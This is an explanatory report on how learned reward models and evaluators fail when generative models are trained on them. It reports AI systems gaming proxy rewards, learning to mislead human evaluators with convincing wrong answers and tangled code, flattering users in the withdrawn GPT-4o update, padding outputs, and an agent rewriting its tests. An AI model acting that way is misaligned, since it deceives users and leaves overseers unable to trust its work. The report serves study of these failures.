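# How learned reward models and evaluators fail when generative models are trained on them

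## How a learned evaluator trains a generative model

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt. Developers build one mostly through imitation, training it to predict large amounts of human-made material and then a smaller set of good examples. Many then add a stage in which the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If another trained model assigns the score, that model is a learned evaluator. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit the evaluator to people's choices between pairs of outputs. RLHF became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

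The evaluator's score, or proxy reward, stands in for true quality, meaning how good or correct an output is by the intended standard. Developers use a proxy because no program can compute the true quality of an essay or a picture. But training acts only on the proxy, and it can keep raising the score while the outputs stop improving or get worse. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward with outputs that do not improve true quality, or that reduce it. Despite the name, it does not require intent. If some bad outputs score high, a procedure that makes high-scoring outputs more frequent will make those bad outputs more frequent too.

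### Tasks without an answer key

An ordinary program can score some tasks, such as arithmetic problems, by checking the final answer against an answer key. A summary, a caption or a helpful reply has no key, since many different versions would be good and many more would be subtly bad. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls such domains non-verifiable because there is no ground truth to check a response against.

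*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains why simpler alternatives to a learned score fall short for summaries. Imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym as the same kind of departure from the human text, and it copies bad human examples along with good ones. ROUGE, the usual formula, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance, while the learned evaluators agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

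A learned score is feasible because judging work is often easier than producing it. Someone who could not write a good poem can often pick the better of two. Comparisons can provide a usable training signal even when nobody can specify what makes a story good. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used pairwise judgements to train a model in creative writing, without human preference data or a stronger teacher model, and people preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

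### Four kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training the combined model on comparisons between outputs. The comparisons may come from people or from another language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the high cost of human annotators as a main reason for using a language model instead.

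An image-text similarity model scores how well a text fits a picture. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text appeared together on the web, and less similar when they did not. The similarity of the two lists is then used as the score. The training data shows only which caption came with which image, not whether the caption was accurate or complete.

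A discriminator is a classifier whose score estimates the probability that an output is human-made rather than generated. In generative adversarial networks, the image generators that made the idea famous, developers retrain the discriminator throughout the generator's training, so the standard the generator has to meet keeps changing.

A judge is a language model, or a vision-language model, that reads the output and assesses it in words before giving a verdict or a grade. Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the results into one score. This is cheap; *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending a total of about $12 on judging for 50 training steps. Some developers use a general-purpose model without further training, and others train the judge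 first. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models graded sample responses criterion by criterion, and the researchers trained a smaller judge to reproduce the median grades.

These evaluators are fitted to different targets: a labeller's choice, the pairing of images and texts on the web, the origin of an output, or another model's grades. Each target is a proxy for true quality that correlates with it over ordinary outputs.

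### The training loop

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and their procedure is a good template for the rest. They started with a language model that already imitated human summaries, and kept an unchanged copy of it for comparison. The model being trained is called the policy, and is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The unchanged copy is called the reference policy.

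1. Collect comparisons. For each post the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and labellers picked the better of each pair. The published dataset holds 64,832 such choices.
2. Fit the evaluator, here a reward model, to predict the choices.
3. Sample outputs from the policy on a batch of posts.
4. Score each summary with the reward model. The score arrives once, for the whole summary.
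5. Update the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely, and go back to step 3 many times.
6. Repeat from step 1, with comparisons of the new policy's outputs.

Training a generative model with a learned evaluator works, despite the failures this report describes. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times larger.

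The other evaluators shorten the loop. CLIP needs no new comparisons, a discriminator takes its labels from the known origin of each output, and a ready-made judge lets the developer begin at step 3. Developers are also tempted to skip step 6 with a reward model, since labeling for the Reddit experiment took thousands of hours. If they do, the evaluator keeps scoring outputs from a policy that did not exist when its training data was collected.

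### From comparisons to a score

Labellers say which of two outputs is better, and training needs a number for each. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, supplies the link. Write r(x, a) for the score of output a on prompt x. The model sets the probability that a labeller prefers a to b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and so minimising, on average over the dataset,

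loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If a reward model scores one caption 1.5 and another 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first caption. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller did prefer it and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other, and the correction to the parameters is larger in the second case.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score on a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A raw score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another output for the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The loss also doesn't depend on why the labeller preferred an output, so the reward model can lower it by using any feature of the text that predicts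 the choice, including features unrelated to quality.

### The objective and the penalty for drift

With a score in hand, the obvious aim is to make its average as high as possible. Developers of RLHF systems usually add a restraint. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write out, training maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

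with the expectation over prompts x and over outputs y that the policy produces. The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the reference policy's. To compute it, take the policy's own outputs and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. It is zero when nothing has changed.

The coefficient β sets how much score is subtracted for each unit of drift from the reference policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, but one scores a point higher. The best policy produces the higher-scoring output about 7 times as often as the other when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1, even if the evaluator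 awarded the extra point by mistake.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs near those the reward model saw in training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted toward programmatically checked answers, and that many developers of reasoning models switch them off. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, omits the penalty. Omitting it is reasonable when the checker is right nearly everywhere, but harder to defend with a learned evaluator, whose reliability depends on outputs staying close to those it was trained on.

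### How a score changes the policy

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. A policy gradient method samples an output, obtains its score, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that output more probable, with a step size proportional to the score. Over many samples this raises the expected score. The method uses only the score, so it works with any evaluator that produces one, even if the evaluator's inner workings are opaque.

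Raw scores work poorly as step sizes for updating the model. If every output scores between 8 and 10, every update makes the sampled output more likely, and only small differences between these large updates distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, and call the result the advantage. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Lambert shows that subtracting such a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

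Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, trains an extra network to predict it. PPO also limits each update: once an output's probability has moved a set fraction in the wanted direction, further movement in that step earns nothing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit and drops the extra network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, samples a group of outputs for each prompt (64 in its own experiments) and computes

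advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Four captions with scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Subtracting the average suits reward models because it removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry fitting leaves in the scores. In the basic version, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so if a caption scores above its group's average, training reinforces any false detail in it along with the rest.

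In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from a policy and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest, without updating the policy. The method is convenient for studying evaluators because n alone controls the strength of the selection.

### Where the process can go wrong

The loop contains three separable faults, and a bad result can come from any of them.

Labellers can reward something other than what the developers intended, and a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will reproduce the mistake. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI project in which labellers rated the resulting summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. For the new experiment, they trained and monitored the labellers closely, and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even well-managed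 labelling gives the reward model an imprecise target.

An evaluator can also fit a sound target badly. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes approximation error, where the reward model cannot represent the preferences, from estimation error, where it overfits the sample of preferences it was trained on. More data and larger models help slowly. In the summarisation experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. A badly fitted evaluator may also rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in its training data without making an output good.

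The remaining fault appears only under optimisation. An evaluator can be accurate on the outputs it was fitted to but wrong about rare ones, and training and selection both favour whatever scores highest. Suppose one in a thousand outputs from the reference policy is of a bad kind that the evaluator wrongly scores above everything else, and that it makes no other errors. A single draw produces the bad kind 0.1% of the time, but with the same evaluator, best-of-100 selects it about 10% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern in training, where quality rose and then fell as they optimised harder.

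A different test exposes each fault. If labellers like the policy's high-scoring outputs but careful experts do not, the target is wrong. If the evaluator's scores don't match the labellers' judgements on fresh pairs of the kind it trained on, the fit is bad. If they match on those pairs but not on the trained policy's outputs, optimisation has led the policy to produce outputs that the evaluator scores wrongly. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the figure developers most often have, cannot reveal this third fault. The KL penalty helps mainly with it and does nothing about a wrong target.

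Wang and colleagues combine all of this into one quantity, the proxy gap, which is true quality minus proxy reward. The quantity is helpful, but the subtraction needs care because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero and true quality has no agreed unit. They also define a proxy as misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, which is a safer formulation.

Hand-written rewards also fail, but their faults lie in rules that people can read. If a programmer scores code by running it on five test inputs, a program that stores the five expected answers gets full marks. This is also reward hacking, but adding tests fixes that particular fault. A learned evaluator's errors, by contrast, are spread across millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can list them in advance. Fixing them usually requires new data and retraining, which may introduce errors elsewhere.

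Rubric-based grading combines a written rubric with a learned judge, and either can be at fault. If a rubric for image captions has no criterion for invented objects, the fault is in the rubric, and a person can add the criterion. If the rubric already has one but the judge marks an invented dog as present in the image, the fault is in the judge, and rewording the rubric may not fix it.

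## The gap between what people prefer and what is correct

An invented case shows how a perfectly fitted reward model can come to favour a wrong answer. Raters compare a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error. They catch the error 30% of the time, and then choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the correct answer only 20% of the time, perhaps because the wrong one is smoother or more confident. The correct answer therefore wins

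0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fits this exactly by scoring the correct answer ln(0.44 / 0.56) relative to the wrong one, which puts it about 0.24 lower.

More data only makes this result more certain. With 100 comparisons, the correct answer has about a one in ten chance of winning a majority by luck and getting the higher score. With 1,000, the chance is below one in ten thousand. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. On fresh comparisons of this pair, the fitted model agrees with 56% of raters' choices, while a model that ranked the correct answer first would agree with 44% and look like the worse evaluator.

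The reversal happens only if raters who miss the error also tend to prefer the wrong answer. If they had chosen at random, the correct answer would have won 65% of the time. If only 20% of those who miss the error choose the correct answer, raters would need to catch the error more than 37.5% of the time for the correct answer to win.

Optimisation then amplifies the majority preference for the wrong answer. Suppose 56% of raters' choices favour the wrong answer, and the reference policy produces the two answers equally often. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives the wrong answer about 92% of the time.

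### What a single score does to disagreement

Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, sorts the failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. A model is misspecified when the link it assumes between scores and choices does not match how people choose. Preferences are ambiguous when the recorded choices do not settle what people wanted. If a rater picks the simpler of two explanations of a tax rule, the record does not show whether an accountant should get the simpler one too. A reward model misgeneralises when it fails on outputs unlike those it was fitted to.

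The 44% case fits this scheme awkwardly. The Bradley-Terry formula describes the choices exactly, the raters have a clear majority preference, and there are no new outputs. Only the assumption that a choice reveals which answer is correct is misspecified.

Developers usually fit one score to all raters' choices, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer a blunt correction to a gentle but vague reply, choosing it 60% of the time. The other 40% dislike bluntness and choose the gentle reply 95% of the time. The blunt correction wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.49 lower, even though most raters prefer it.

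A pool of raters can also have inconsistent preferences even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B in two-thirds of comparisons, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce that cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, so the reward model doesn't distinguish between them, even though every rater did.

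### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. True quality depends on many features of an output, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator reduces them to a score or a pass mark, so outputs of different quality can get the same score. In their example, a flawed evaluator cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. They attribute reward hacking to three forces: this loss of information, optimisation that pushes the policy towards outputs where the loss matters, and mutual adaptation between policy and evaluator, which can stabilise shared blind spots.

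They also sort hacks into four levels by what the policy exploits. At the lowest level, the policy exaggerates surface features such as flattery or length. At the second, it fabricates derivations that end in the right answer, and at the third, it writes text that triggers a judge's approval regardless of quality. At the highest level, it changes the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests meant to check its program.

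The sorting is useful, but the explanation is weaker than it looks. Reducing many features to one number cannot be the fault in itself, because in the survey's own notation true quality is also one number computed from those features. A score can discard almost everything about an output and do no harm if it keeps outputs in the right order. In the 44% case, the two answers receive different scores in the wrong order, which loss of information alone does not explain. Even when a good and a bad output do tie, a further premise is needed to explain why training would favour the bad one. Wang and colleagues supply one, that the bad output is often easier to produce, and much of their explanation depends on it. The third force is not necessary either, since best-of-n sampling with a frozen evaluator can select bad outputs without any mutual adaptation.

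The hypothesis explains flattery and length bias after the fact, as features that survived compression and that training then amplified. The survey gives no way to determine before training which features will survive. If policies had become curt and disagreeable instead, the same explanation would have fit.

The hypothesis seems to predict that an evaluator that retains more of what matters should hold up better under optimisation. The survey itself cites a mixed result. Reward models that reason before scoring beat answer-only ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained on their scores. Validation accuracy may be a poor measure of how much an evaluator retains, but then the hypothesis needs another measure. Until it has one, it mostly describes failures that people have already found.

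### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A more exact claim comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, on a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

So the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

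In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. The first case is a robot whose policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this case because it never ranks a worse list above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

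If the robot can act at random, the proxy that ignored the kitchen also becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 point a day under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns, on average, 0.9 points a day under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases, where either one of the rewards gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is a weighted average, so shifting a little probability from some behaviours to others changes it in proportion. Unless the two rewards respond to every such shift in the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies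 close to the proxy's optimum. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies with differing behaviour, but a generative model's probabilities vary continuously, so its possible policies are not a finite set.

An evaluator can be hackable in the theorem's sense even when maximising its score leads to the best output. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with true quality 0, 1 and 2, and an evaluator scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. It ranks every output correctly but is still hackable. A policy that gives the best output 70% of the time and the worst 30% averages 1.4 on both score and true quality. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle output raises the score to 1.5 but lowers the true quality to 1. Training that maximises the score need never make that switch, because it moves towards the best output, which also has the highest score.

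Hackability depends only on which pairs of policies exist, not on how much true quality is lost between them or how likely training is to move from one to the other. It is also symmetric, so it includes cases where the proxy undervalues good behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would miss the achievement, but there is no need to worry that training might produce it. They state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does show that a learned evaluator cannot be certified as safe to optimise without limit merely because it is a simplified version of the right standard.

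Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the unhackability condition too restrictive and start from how developers choose proxies. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy yields a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This standard allows for training runs that succeed, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes it as less strict. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward when training penalises departure from the base policy, and a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty.

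Under their threshold, a policy whose true quality rises, peaks and then falls halfway back to its starting level does not count as reward hacking, even though the developer has trained it too long. A proxy can also correlate with true quality on average but favour worse answers on some group of prompts. For example, if raters judge easy questions well but subtle ones as poorly as in the 44% case, a reward model trained on their judgments would correlate with correctness overall and still favour errors on the subtle questions.

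### Does training on approval produce persuasive errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training leads models to make errors that people miss. It separated three quantities: correctness, the judgement of people working under a time limit, and the cheaper automatic reward used in training.

One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO against two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments, and a general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 unit tests each. Here the researchers used a rule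 that rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose it after watching people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

They then hired 35 experienced readers to evaluate the questions and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them and the evaluators made more mistakes.

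| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, readers were wrong on these problems more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

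Lack of effort does not explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on each of the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests. Wen and colleagues also trained control models directly on correctness, and these improved at the task and misled people far less often.

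The paper presents these results as the outcome of standard practice, but critics later questioned that claim. They examined the published code and found that the training runs had cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. The remaining text did not contain the answer to most questions, and the reward models saw none of the story. When the answer was missing, the policy could only guess and argue well for its guess, and the reward model could judge only how well it argued. The critics reran the version with the general reward, giving both models the full story, using a policy with a longer context window and prompting it to reason before answering. Score and accuracy then rose together.

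The critics' rerun is also limited, because it covered only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. When they removed the story text again but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the score rose, so the missing text does not account for the whole difference. They also found that about 30% of the programming problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, a milder fault than the missing story text. The original team replied that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the story simulates raters who have no time to check a long document.

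The human measurements still hold despite this dispute, since people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. But in the question-answering experiments, the policy mostly could not know the answer and the evaluator could not check it. The results show what optimisation does under those conditions, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the relevant material is available. The dispute weakens the programming result less, but that experiment used a hand-written rule as its reward rather than a learned evaluator.

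### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is false. Training on human approval probably encourages it, because agreement is pleasant and easy to recognise, while accuracy takes work to check. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of human preference data found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views.

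Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias passes into the policy. They grant the reward model unlimited data and capacity, so that nothing is left to blame on a poor fit. For a prompt containing a false belief, they compare replies that agree with it and replies that correct it. If P is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing reply to a given correction, the quantity that matters is the average of

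ln(P / (1 − P))

over all such pairs. When the Bradley-Terry form fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies get the higher average score exactly when this quantity is positive.

Because of the logarithm, a reply can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean score. Suppose an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, very clear correction 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the heavy loss to the tenth correction outweighs the narrow wins over the other nine. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher mean score.

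They then derive how far optimisation moves the policy. Let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing, M₁ the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing replies, M₀ the same average over its corrections, and Z the average over all its replies. The best policy's probability of agreeing differs from p by

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

If the reference policy never agrees with the false belief, p is 0 and nothing changes. Shapira and colleagues take this to mean that a model confident in its own knowledge is protected. But the protection can be weak. With the score gap of 0.24 from the rater example and β at 0.1, a policy that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 10% of the time.

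To measure how common such gaps are, they took factual questions and added a user's mistake, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge ("Are you sure?") to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies instructed to endorse the mistake and 64 instructed to correct it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, best-of-n selection picked more sycophantic replies as n grew, and on the others it picked fewer.

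These reward models therefore scored correction above agreement on most prompts, and optimising a policy against them on those prompts should make it more truthful. The experiment cannot show why they scored agreement higher on the rest. Public reward models are trained on finite data and fit it imperfectly, so a higher score for agreement on a particular prompt may reflect the raters' bias or the model's error. Replies written for the experiment may also differ from natural ones in fluency or tone.

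Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters favour replies that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, and weaker when an independent rater does. They have not tested this, but a test would help to separate the causes.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chatbot feedback buttons collect ratings of that kind from the people who wrote the prompts. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the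 previous version the next day.

In its short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, it described several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

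This can happen even if no single signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 below a frank one, and the user-rating signal scores it 1 point above. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower overall. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts it 0.1 ahead, so training now favors the flattering reply.

OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and it came without an experiment that removed only the user-rating signal. The case is therefore consistent with the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, but it does not isolate that cause. It is better evidence of how testing can miss sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and the model did well on its general evaluations. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, but that trial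 relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, which favoured the same agreeable behaviour that the new reward signal had encouraged. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. It later called that decision wrong and committed to blocking releases over such qualitative warnings even when user trials look good.

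## Shortcuts and blind spots in learned evaluators

Even if raters always chose the better of two answers, a reward model trained on their choices could learn something other than quality, because a finite set of comparisons does not determine how the model should score answers unlike those in the set.

### Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons

Suppose every preferred answer in a training set is correct and long, and every rejected answer is wrong and short. A simple reward model gives *a* points for correctness and *b* points for length, so the scores in each training pair differ by *a* + *b*, and the loss depends only on that sum. A model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 rewards only correctness, while a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 rewards only length, yet both give every recorded choice a probability of σ(2), or 88%. But when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one,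 the first model gives the correct answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 12%.

Different scoring functions can fit the same comparisons. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper on machine learning in general, defines an underspecification gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. In its example, several models give similar answers to questions about pictures but rely on different visual features. A multimodal reward model can even rely on the text alone.

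Training favours whichever of these functions rely on features the network already represents strongly, because it changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. Suppose the network's internal signal for length is three times as strong as its signal for correctness. If both weights start at zero, the weight on length grows three times as fast. It also multiplies a signal three times as strong, so length contributes nine times as much to the score. When the scores of the two answers in a training pair are 2 points apart, length accounts for 1.8 points and correctness for 0.2. The model then gives a long wrong answer an 83% chance of beating a short correct one.

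Pairs in which length and correctness conflict would correct an evaluator's reliance on length, but a few of them have little effect. If length predicts 95% of the choices, learning to recognise correctness improves the fit only on the remaining 5%. Real labels are also noisy, so a few per cent of exceptions would look much like ordinary disagreement between raters.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models can disagree even when they fit the data equally well. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models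 averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretrained copies each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

Some of those disagreements may be near ties between equally good summaries, so the scores are more informative. Any noisy evaluator tends to overrate its own top choice, so a second evaluator should score that choice lower. But reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy as the one that made the choice scored it higher than reward models fine-tuned from other copies. Noise from fine-tuning can't explain that difference, so the models had inherited some of their errors from pretraining. The reward models also agreed less as a policy was trained on one of them, and agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak.

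### What a larger evaluator improves

In the same experiments, increasing the reward models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 71.4% on summaries and from 66.7% to 69.2% on helpful dialogue. But at every size, models from different pretrained copies picked different summaries more than half the time, and the gap in their scores remained.

One would expect this from the two-weight example. A larger network can represent better scoring functions, but also bad ones that fit the same data. More capacity might also help if a larger pretrained model represents correctness so strongly that it becomes easier to learn than length. Accuracy on familiar comparisons can't be used to check whether this has happened, because both correctness and length predict those choices.

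*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) stated that a reward model should be accurate even in situations that the trained system has never visited. In an Atari experiment it reports, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new player from scratch. The reward model's score rose during training while the actual game score plummeted.

Evaluators also misrank pairs they were trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a 435-million-parameter reward model before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's agreement with the raters rose from 57% of pairs to 74%. The trained model scored the rejected answer higher on the other 26%, including 8% of all pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly.

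A larger model could fit more of those pairs but might not be a better evaluator. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its preferences agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Many of the misranked pairs may therefore be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model with enough capacity to memorise them would learn the mistakes. However, GPT-4 Turbo is not an independent check, because it may share some of the reward model's preferences.

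### Length and other surface features

Length is the best-documented shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. These were WebGPT, in which people judged long answers to questions; Stack, in which upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies in conversations. In all three, training made the outputs longer and raised their scores.

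To find how much of the score increase came from longer outputs, the researchers grouped outputs by length into 20-token bands and measured the increase within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase came from higher scores at similar lengths, and the rest came from longer outputs.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula whose reward rises as an output approaches a target length and falls beyond it. A panel of language models compared the policy's outputs after PPO with its outputs before PPO.

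| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after PPO | Share of score gain at similar lengths | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The panel may favour long answers, which would inflate both methods' win rates, but a control makes this less likely to explain the whole result. When the researchers sampled eight outputs from the original WebGPT policy and kept the longest, the outputs were longer than those from the policy trained on the length formula (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The KL penalty seems to have mattered, because without it the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty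 discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy wrote longer outputs by describing things more fully.

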